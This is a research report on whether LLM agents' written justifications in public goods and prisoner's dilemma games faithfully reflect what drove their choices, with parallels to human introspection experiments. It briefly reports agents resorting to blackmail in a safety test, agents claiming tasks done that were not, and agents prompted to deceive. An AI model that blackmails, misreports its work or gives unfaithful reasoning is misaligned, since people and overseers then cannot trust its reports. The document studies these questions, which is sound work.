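# Do AI agents' written justifications reveal why they cooperate or exploit in multi-agent games?

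## Games, rules and the texts that agents write

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can play games of cooperation. A researcher gives the model a role, shows it the state of the game and lets it choose an action. A model used this way is called an agent. Most researchers also ask the agent to explain its choice in writing. An agent that put all its tokens into a common fund might write that it wanted to raise the group's total, and one that kept them might write that it was protecting its own payoff. There is reason to doubt that these justifications give the agents' actual reasons, since in some experiments agents wrote nearly the same justification in a condition where they cooperated and in one where they exploited each other.

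Social scientists, safety evaluators and engineers all rely on the texts that agents write. Social scientists have begun to use language models as substitutes for human participants, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) extends this work to groups of agents that compete for power. Such a simulation could reproduce what people do and still mislead researchers about why they do it. Safety evaluators also need to know why agents act as they do. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which agents with access to a fictional company's e-mail sometimes resorted to blackmail when their goals came into conflict. An evaluator looking for the trigger would naturally turn to the model's own text. Engineers do the same when something goes wrong, and Google advises developers who get an unexpected response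 from its Gemini models to read the accompanying summaries of the model's thoughts to see how it reached its conclusion.

### Three games

In a social dilemma, each player chooses between cooperating, which helps the group but leaves that player worse off, and defecting, which helps the player but harms the group. Each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

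The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, with only two players. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Researchers often have the same pair play many rounds, so that each player can respond to what the other did before. Van Duijn and colleagues report one such experiment in which GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once.

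The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment of *e* tokens and contributes some number *c* of them to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total contribution *C* by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players *N*, and divides the result equally among all players, whatever each of them put in. A player's payoff is therefore:

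payoff = (*e* − *c*) + α × *C* / *N*

In an example with four players, each starts with 20 tokens and the factor is 1.6. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same endowment and factor with groups of seven. If all four players contribute everything, the project's 80 tokens grow to 128 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the project's 60 tokens grow to 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the free-rider also has the 20 tokens it kept and ends with 44. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20.

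The free-rider gains because a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens (1.6 divided by 4) to the player who gives it, although it returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each token a player keeps is therefore worth 0.6 more to that player, whatever the others do, which comes to 12 over 20 tokens. Here, exploiting means defecting against players who cooperate, as the free-rider did.

The rules vary between studies. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents each contribute a share of their accumulated wealth, and the multiplication factor is 3, so a contributed token returns 0.3 tokens to its giver. Because wealth carries over between rounds, early choices affect how much every agent can contribute later.

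In a common-pool resource game, by contrast, players take from a shared stock that they ought to leave partly alone. For example, a lake holds 80 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season's catch doubles, up to a limit of 80. If four fishers take 10 tonnes each, 40 remain and the lake recovers fully. If one of them takes 30 instead, only 20 remain and the lake recovers to 40. From then on, the four can take no more than 5 tonnes each per season without shrinking the stock further. A player exploits the others by taking so much that too little is left for them. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, a simulation in which smaller models often exhausted the resource.

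### What a rule changes

Here, a rule is anything that determines how choices lead to outcomes, such as the payoffs, a voting procedure, a cap or a sanction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three tokens away from another member.

At that rate, if each of the three contributors in the four-player example spends 2 tokens on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26 instead of 44. It would have done better by contributing, which would have left it with 32. But the contributors now have 22 instead of 24, and each would rather leave the punishing to the other two. If one does, the free-rider loses only 12 and ends with exactly 32, so it gains nothing by contributing. Players can therefore free-ride on punishment too,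 a problem economists call a second-order dilemma.

Unlike a sanction, which penalizes certain choices, a cap makes them impossible. If the lake has a limit of 10 tonnes per fisher, nobody can take 30. A fisher who cares about the lake and one who would empty it if allowed then bring home the same catch, so an observer can't tell them apart by their catches.

Under other rules, an authority handles enforcement. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares this kind of costly, voluntary punishment with a top-down scheme in which a program monitors a simulated market and escalates penalties for offenders.

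A rule that changes how people behave may not have the same effect on agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game with a punishment stage. In earlier experiments with people, such a stage had raised final-round contributions by roughly twelve tokens. Among the agents, it produced no gain at any model size tested. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor in round 1, before there was any history to react to.

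Researchers test what a rule does by running the same game in several conditions, or versions that differ in a feature they control. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* crosses four such features, including the underlying model, whether agents can see who contributed what, and whether they know when the game will end. This gives 36 conditions, with three games in each.

### How an experiment runs

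An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that writes the prompts, reads the answers and keeps the records. The experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shows the usual cycle.

At each decision the harness sends the agent a prompt with the rules, the payoff formula, the round number and the agent's earnings so far. The prompt also contains the agent's record for the last five rounds and anonymous data on what the other players did and earned. The researchers deliberately left out any goal, such as earning as much as possible or helping the group. The prompt ends with a request for a reply in a fixed format, with a "reasoning" field followed by the number of tokens. The harness extracts the number, calculates everyone's payoff, adds the result to the history and starts the next round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) follows much the same procedure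 with groups of three, but its prompts also include worked examples of the payoffs and the group's full history.

Extracting an agent's action from its text can introduce errors. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, agents give the decision to punish in free text, and a parser converts it to a number. If the parser misreads a sentence, the record will show a mismatch between the agent's words and its action that is only a parsing error.

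In this cycle, the order of the fields and the agent's memory both affect how useful a justification is as evidence. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasons can influence the number only if they are written before it. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the agent's record of past rounds includes its own justifications, so a sentence that had no effect on the choice in round 3 may still affect the choice in round 4.

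Agents can cite their own payoff to justify opposite choices. The model Llama-3.3-70B contributed all 20 tokens in one round and wrote that this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The model o1-mini contributed nothing and wrote that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama's justification also mentions the rewards and punishments that other players might hand out, while o1-mini's mentions that its group has no sanctions. But the two agents differed in their underlying model, group and history, and comparing the texts cannot show which of these differences produced the opposite choices.

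### Four kinds of text

"The agent's reasoning" can refer to four different things, and they do not have the same value as evidence.

Private reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before it acts and that the other players do not see. Reasoning models, such as o1-mini, produce it at length before every answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version that some providers return instead. A justification is what the agent writes when asked to explain its choice, often after making it. A message is text for the other players. Unlike with the other kinds of text, the agent may benefit from how a message affects its reader. For example, an agent may gain from promising to contribute, whether or not it keeps the promise.

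A single label can cover more than one of these categories. In the reply format described above, the "reasoning" field comes before the number. For a model without private reasoning, such as Llama-3.3-70B, this field contains all the written thinking that precedes the choice. But o1-mini fills in the field after private reasoning in which it may already have chosen a number, so the text is closer to an after-the-fact justification.

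Researchers can read the justifications and messages of any model because these are ordinary output. Access to a model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, depends on the provider. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers get the full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide to the company's open-weight models, describes the raw reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research and advises developers not to show it to end users. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, returns the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

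Closed models, which run only on their owners' servers, give much less. Google's interface returns only summaries of Gemini's thoughts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose its hosted models' raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Thinking*, is the most explicit. It says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that on current models even the summary is off by default. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. Anthropic also warns that several of its models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply, so a researcher who wants a justification has to avoid phrasing the request that way.

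The closest a researcher can get to a closed model's private reasoning is a summary written by another model. If the summary of a free-rider's reasoning doesn't mention sanctions, the researcher can't tell whether the reasoning never mentioned them or the summarizer left them out.

### Drivers, and what makes a text faithful

Testing whether a text gives the real reasons for a choice requires a definition of a real reason that does not depend on the text. In this report, a real reason is a driver, meaning a factor that would change the choice or its probability if it were changed while all else stayed the same. The definition includes probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead an agent to contribute in one run and free-ride in the next. To test whether a sanction is a driver, a researcher therefore runs the game many times with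 the sanction and many times without it, and compares how often the agents contribute.

The driver of a choice can be something that people would not call a reason. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models state with the preferences that their choices reveal, and found that a minor change in a prompt's format could often flip the choice. A choice can also have more than one driver.

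A text is faithful if it correctly states what drove the choice it explains. Van Duijn and colleagues instead define faithfulness as the degree to which a model's stated reasoning is causally responsible for its output. A text can be faithful under one definition but not the other. A justification written after the choice cannot have caused it, but it can still correctly report what did. A chain of thought may lead to the choice yet omit the detail in the prompt that influenced the reasoning.

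Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and consistency. A text is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and consistent if it matches the action. Suppose an agent plays the four-player game under a sanction, contributes all 20 tokens and writes, "I contribute everything because the group earns most when everyone does." The text is consistent because it matches the action, and plausible because its arithmetic is correct. Now suppose the agent contributes everything in 90 of 100 games with the sanction, but in only 15 of 100 games without it. The sanction is a strong driver of the agent's contributions, so the text is unfaithful because it does not mention the sanction.

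To test whether the reason the agent gave influenced its choice at all, the researcher could run another comparison that keeps the sanction but lowers the factor from 1.6 to 1, so that contributions no longer add to the group's earnings. If the agent then contributes less often, the text was incomplete but partly right. If it contributes as often as before, the group's earnings probably had little to do with the choice. Conversely, an explanation such as "I took the first option because it was listed first" would strike most readers as odd but might be perfectly faithful.

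Inconsistency is the easiest of these faults to detect, because a single run can expose it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a two-week trial in which agents with access to e-mail and file systems reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not, a mismatch that anyone with the logs could see. Checking the logs would never expose the unfaithful sentence about the group's earnings, because only the games without the sanction show that it is unfaithful.

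## What identical justifications under opposite outcomes can prove

Suppose agents play the public goods game in two conditions. They cooperate in one and exploit each other in the other, but nearly every justification in both conditions contains the phrase "I want to maximize my long-run payoff." A reader can't tell from this phrase why the agents cooperated in one condition and not in the other, but the pattern doesn't show that their stated reasons are false.

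### How much a shared phrase tells a reader

In a hypothetical example, the phrase appears in 90% of cooperative runs and 88% of exploitative ones, and the two kinds of run are equally common. Out of 100 runs of each kind, 178 contain the phrase, and 90 of those are cooperative. Reading the phrase therefore raises a reader's estimate of the probability that the run was cooperative only from 50% to 50.6%.

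Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(phrase | cooperation) / P(phrase | exploitation)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.88, or about 1.02. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, this ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another, regardless of how large the two probabilities are. A rare phrase can therefore be more useful than a common one. If a phrase appeared in 9% of cooperative runs and 3% of exploitative ones, the ratio would be 3, and finding the phrase would raise the probability that a run was cooperative from 50% to 75%.

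Reading more justifications of the same kind helps very little. With the 90% and 88% figures, a reader would need more than a thousand justifications from one kind of run, on average, to reach odds of ten to one. Even that estimate holds only if the justifications are independent, and within a run they often aren't, because the harness may put an agent's earlier reasons back into its prompt.

Researchers already know whether the agents cooperated, and they read the justifications to find out why. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that many such questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that a real cause can fail to answer them. He borrows an example from David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis went to Monash partly because he wanted to be where he had good friends. But he had good friends at Oxford too, so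 that wish does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. An invitation from Monash does explain it, if Oxford did not also invite him.

Like Lewis's wish to be near friends, the wish to maximize long-run payoff may be a real motive in both conditions without explaining why choices differ between them. To show that this stated motive is false, a researcher would have to change the long-run payoff and find that the agents choose as before. At least five explanations fit the identical texts, and only some of them make the justifications unfaithful.

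### Boilerplate

The phrase may be boilerplate that the model produces whenever someone asks for a reason in a game, whatever led to the choice. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes Donald Davidson's observation that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". An AI agent can likewise cite a good reason for contributing but contribute because of something else.

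If the phrase is boilerplate, it should persist where it no longer makes sense. For example, an agent might still write about its long-run payoff after being told that this is the last round. Its choice to cooperate or exploit should also stay the same when the researcher changes how much it can earn in later rounds.

Finding the same reasons in run after run does not rule out boilerplate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analyzes 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. It concedes that such reasoning may rationalize choices rather than determine them, but argues that consistent patterns across runs suggest the thoughts capture something meaningful about the decisions. Boilerplate would be at least as consistent, so text that changes when a cause of the choice changes would be better evidence of a link to the decision.

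### A true but incomplete reason

An agent can also have the same aim in both conditions but act on different facts. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. At every similarity level, the models cited their own payoff as an important consideration in their reasoning.

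The arithmetic shows how one aim can lead to both choices. Suppose an agent treats the similarity *s* as the probability that the other agent will make the same choice, and assumes that it will otherwise defect. The expected payoffs are then:

cooperate: 2 × *s* + 0 × (1 − *s*) = 2*s*

defect: 1 × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1

Cooperating earns more points than defecting when the similarity *s* is above 50%. It earns 0.4 points at 20% similarity and 1.2 at 60%, while defecting earns 1 at both. In two of the responses that Kundu and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 3 Flash derived the 50% threshold, then defected at 20% and cooperated at 60%. "I maximize my points" would truthfully describe both choices.

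The stated reason could also be boilerplate, particularly since the prompt had told the models to maximize their points. Kundu and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs, since a true reason should predict how the agent responds. When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 points, and the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 6, the threshold in this calculation fell from 50% to 20%. With a reward of 10 and a lone defector's payoff of 11, it fell to 10%. Under the higher payoffs, three of the five models they retested, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. Their choices moved in the direction that an interest in points would predict, which is good evidence that the interest was real.

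GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. In one response at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who think alike will both defect. It shared the other models' aim but drew a different conclusion from the similarity score. Knowing an agent's aim and the facts in its prompt may therefore not be enough to predict its choice.

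### A driver the text omits

Sometimes a factor that the text omits changes the choice in a way that the stated reason cannot explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may also be acting partly because some members have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. A press release about obesity would then say only true things about the tax's benefits but omit one of the reasons the government introduced it.

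An incomplete reason also leaves out something that influenced the choice. "I maximize my points" does not mention the similarity score, which affected most of the models' choices, but it explains why the score matters, because the score bears on how many points the agent can expect. The same aim would not account for an effect of the prompt's wording. When Kundu and colleagues expressed the score as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma 4 31B stopped cooperating except at 0% difference. Being 20% different is the same as being 80% similar when calculating points, so an agent that cited only its expected points would have left out an influence on its choice.

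Three models also cooperated in some runs when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable. All three had defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Mentioning a score was enough to change their behavior, even though they had no number to use in a calculation.

If a factor that the justification omits drives the choice, changing that factor should change the choice but leave the justification much the same. Someone who predicts the choice from the stated aim and all the facts relevant to it should then do badly.

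### Measures too coarse to see a difference

Justifications that a researcher's measure treats as identical may still differ. Kundu and colleagues used a language model (an LLM judge) to sort the models' reasoning into 17 categories. One category, "individual utility maximization", covers any attempt to get the highest personal payoff. It can fit both an agent that defects because it regards the two decisions as independent and one that cooperates because it expects the other agent to follow the same reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced examples of both at 80% similarity.

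The justifications did differ in a narrower category, "superrationality", the idea that players in the same position are likely to reach the same decision. It became steadily more common as similarity rose, peaking at 96% of responses. A researcher who counted only references to personal payoff in the same texts would have missed this change.

Asking agents to choose a reason from a list has the same drawback. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of agents the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, let each decide whether to apologize, and then asked for their next moves. Each agent also chose one of six codes to explain its decision on the apology. GPT-5.5 chose "repair_trust" in a trial that led to mutual cooperation, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in one that led to mutual defection. In its full message, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate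 with OptionA", although Option A was defection, and it then chose Option A. Claude had apparently confused the labels, at least in its message, but the code it chose doesn't show this.

A computer can also miss a difference between justifications if its measure is poor. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied agents whose prompts told them to deceive their opponents. They trained a classifier to detect an intention to break a promise from the words and word pairs in the agents' private reasoning. It scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.65. A classifier that used the model's internal activations scored 1.00. The private reasoning may have contained nothing about the intention, but the test could easily have missed a difference, because counting words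 largely ignores how they fit together and the agents had honestly meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in which they promised to.

If the measure is too coarse, readers who see the full texts but not the outcomes should be able to sort the texts by outcome better than chance. They should also be able to do this on new runs, because anyone who searches a fixed set of texts long enough will find some phrase that separates them by coincidence.

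### One policy, two outcomes

Agents can reach opposite outcomes even when they all have the same policy, meaning what an agent would do after each possible history. Suppose four agents play the public goods game with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. Each contributes everything if at least two of the other three contributed in the last round, and nothing otherwise.

If three agents contribute in the first round, each of them sees two other contributors and the fourth agent sees three, so all four contribute in every later round. If only one agent contributes, it sees no other contributors and the rest see one, so nobody contributes again. If two agents contribute, each sees only one other contributor and stops, while the two who kept their tokens see two contributors and start. The pairs then swap roles every round.

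| Contributors in round 1 | Contributors in round 2 | Contributors in round 3 | Payoffs from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all 4 | all 4 | 32 each |
| 2 | the other 2 | the first 2 | 16 for contributors, 36 for the rest |
| 1 | none | none | 20 each |

In all three groups, an agent that writes "I match the others" accurately describes its policy and gives the real reason for its choice, which is what the others did in the previous round. The groups differ only in how they started. Where two agents contributed at first, each agent exploits the contributors in one round and contributes in the next, and could truthfully write the same justification both times.

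Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the classic warning against inferring people's dispositions from a group's outcome. He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, so the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person riots alone. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a single troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical. In Granovetter's model nobody leaves the riot, so the number of rioters cannot fall. Agents in a repeated game can withdraw their contributions, which is why the two pairs above can keep trading places.

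Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe a game in which reciprocating agents fell out of step in this way. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They could not communicate, and the researchers flipped each move with 10% probability to simulate mistakes. The agents cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6, one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", and from then on each responded to the other's latest move. When one cooperated again, the other was still retaliating, and then the roles reversed. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected for the rest of the game.

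Strict tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, shows why this happens. After a single defection, two such players take turns defecting. If the player due to cooperate then defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern.

The observed game is a less clear-cut case than the example with four agents, because the first defection was a deliberate test rather than a reaction, and the agents' reasoning changed once they had given up on each other. The agents' policy also changed when the researchers allowed messages. Agents with no special instructions about honesty returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.09 without messages. Part of the difference between the two conditions therefore came from agents responding differently to the same situation, not only from how their moves happened to line up.

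### Comparing choices after the same history

Two groups of agents can share a policy and never face the same situation. In the example with four agents, every agent in the cooperative group sees three contributors from the third round on, while every agent in the other group sees none, so running more rounds would not show whether the groups' policies differ. A researcher can find out by giving agents from both groups an identical history and comparing their choices, which is easy because the history is text in a prompt.

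Inferring agents' policies from their past games is less reliable. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trains a classifier to recognize four standard strategies from sequences of moves. The classifier was about 94% accurate on simulated play that included some random errors, but a single sequence can fit several strategies. If both players always cooperate, for example, either one may be an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player that never had cause to retaliate.

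Ufeoshi and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the preceding round and recording each agent's next choice separately. Their results show why the joint outcome is a poor substitute for an agent's own choice. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had exploited its opponent and apologized, it cooperated in about 99% of the next rounds, but its opponent, another copy of the same model, cooperated in only 46%. Mutual cooperation therefore failed more than half the time, almost always because the opponent did not cooperate.

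The histories being compared have to match in everything the agent sees, not just in the latest result. After cooperating with an opponent that defected, Mistral Large 3 apologized every time. All 30 trials ended in mutual defection when the prompt contained only that round. When it also contained an earlier round, 103 of 480 trials ended in mutual cooperation, and in almost all of those the earlier round had been mutual cooperation too. The same apology could therefore accompany different behavior, depending on the earlier round.

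### Why different justifications do not prove faithfulness

When agents behave differently, neither identical nor different justifications can prove whether the text is true. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose contributions rose over the game were 63.4 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than agents whose contributions fell. A gap that large makes the text a useful guide to how an agent behaves, but it doesn't show whether the arguments led to the behavior or the agents wrote whatever suited the contribution they were about to make.

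Suppose an agent like the one in the earlier example contributes because of a sanction but writes only about the group's earnings. Without the sanction, it keeps its tokens and writes, "I keep my tokens because that gives me the highest payoff." A reader could tell the two conditions apart from the text alone, even though neither justification mentions the sanction that changed the agent's choice.

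### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

When agents give identical justifications but reach opposite outcomes, a researcher should first give agents in both conditions the same game histories and compare how often they contribute. If the rates match across a wide range of histories, the agents probably have the same policy, and their interactions caused the outcomes to diverge. If the same history leads agents to contribute in 80% of runs in one condition and 20% in the other, the condition itself has changed their policy.

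The researcher can then check whether the justifications are alike by giving the full texts to readers who do not know which condition produced each one. The readers should develop a way to sort the texts using one set of runs, then test it on another. If it works on the second set, the original measure was too coarse, although the difference they found may still be unrelated to what caused the choice.

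To tell boilerplate from a true reason, a researcher has to change the factor that the justification names. If an agent writes "I want to maximize my long-run payoff", the researcher could vary the number of remaining rounds or the value of future cooperation and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. The result suggests boilerplate if the agent's choice never changes, and a true reason if it changes as the stated aim predicts. In the second case, the researcher can then look for what made the same aim lead to different choices.

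To find an influence that a justification omits, the researcher has to change things that should not matter to an agent with the stated aim, such as the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. If the choice changes while the justification stays the same, the justification has left out something that influenced the choice. An agent can give a true reason and still omit another influence. Gemma 4 31B cooperated at lower similarity levels when cooperation earned more points, as an agent interested in points would, but it also largely stopped cooperating when the wording changed from "similar" to "different".

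## Experiments on people who explain their choices

Psychologists compared people's explanations of their choices with the measured causes decades before anyone could do the same with a language model. They changed something that might influence a choice, checked whether it did, and asked people why they chose as they did.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a survey in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied it when asked directly whether position could have influenced them. The effect is visible only across many people's choices, so a person who chose once could not have noticed it from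 their own choice.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which the researchers had picked to bring particular answers to mind later. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

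Some students' explanations may have been complete. If 20 out of 100 students answer "Tide" after seeing the cue, about 10 would probably have done so without it, and their explanations don't show which 10. The experiment proves that the group's explanations left out an influence on their answers, but it can't show that any particular student's explanation was wrong.

People also named causes that had no effect. In a third experiment, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

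Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Participants read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The file varied in five respects, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and participants said how much each had affected their judgments. Observers who never saw the file guessed how the same five factors would affect their own judgments. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

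| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports vs. real effects | Participants' reports vs. observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers were both right about the intelligence judgment, where common sense is a good guide, and both were wrong in much the same way about the other three. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that even a correct explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The exact correlations are imprecise because each rests on only five factors. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

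### Defending a choice they had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify false explanations in individual people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26%.

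Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so it cannot have been the reason for choosing the original face. A few still fit the original choice, such as one that praised the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped-in photo wasn't smiling.

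This effect, which the researchers called choice blindness, resembles agents writing the same justification whether they cooperate or exploit. A reader can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the person made the choice it explains. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up reasons for their real choices too. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because people could know why they made their real choices and make up reasons only when someone tricks them.

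The basic result has held up. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerized version of the task in Singapore, participants noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. Researchers disagree about whether participants missed the other swaps or just didn't mention them. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps during the task but more than half afterwards. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered people's own ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But once they knew that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of trials, so most evidently still remembered something of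 their first opinion.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person mentioned the swap, and the researchers consider this conclusive proof that people notice more than they report. That goes a little too far, because pupils might respond to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of. Participants also had five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke, and the researchers didn't use a card trick to persuade them that the picture must be theirs.

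Which side is right makes little difference to a reader of the explanations, because a participant who notices the swap and politely explains the wrong picture has still given a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to this pessimism in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that psychologists had often asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to voice those thoughts, but explaining them afterwards means retrieving them from long-term memory, which takes more effort than making a plausible guess.

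Some questions even encourage participants to guess. One experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why. Nobody can answer that from memory, because participants never compare their own thinking with that of people in another condition. At best, they could remember what they were thinking at the time, and the researcher would have to make the comparison.

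Explanations given at the time of a choice can predict actions extremely well. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule on each trial before placing a card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This match doesn't prove that the stated rule produced the action.

Timing cannot account for all the errors, because Nisbett and Wilson often asked their questions within seconds of the choice. A better explanation of the stockings result, which also follows from Ericsson and Simon's model, is that shoppers never paid attention to position and so had nothing to remember. But in that case thinking aloud would not have revealed the effect of position either, because shoppers would have talked about the knit and the sheerness while drifting to the right. Ericsson and Simon accept that spoken thoughts can be incomplete,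 and that steps tend to drop out of them as practice makes a task automatic. What a person says while choosing is therefore good evidence of what they considered, but it does not reliably rule out the influence of factors they didn't mention.

Recent work suggests that people can also explain some choices accurately after making them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes or two movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for movies. People were less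 accurate about how they had decided, such as whether they had used a shortcut like considering only one attribute.

Their explanations also passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described the weights and methods less accurately than the participant did. This is good evidence that people know some things about their own choices that outsiders don't. But the participants were deliberately weighing factors from a list in front of them, so the result doesn't show how well people detect an influence like the position of the stockings.

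### Fairness and the option not to know

Economists have tested one common reason, fairness, by watching what people do when they can avoid learning whom their choice will hurt. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang used a game in which one player, the divider, picks one of two options and the other player has no say. The game has two versions:

| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
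|---|---|---|
| Option A | divider $6, other $1 | divider $6, other $5 |
| Option B | divider $5, other $5 | divider $5, other $1 |

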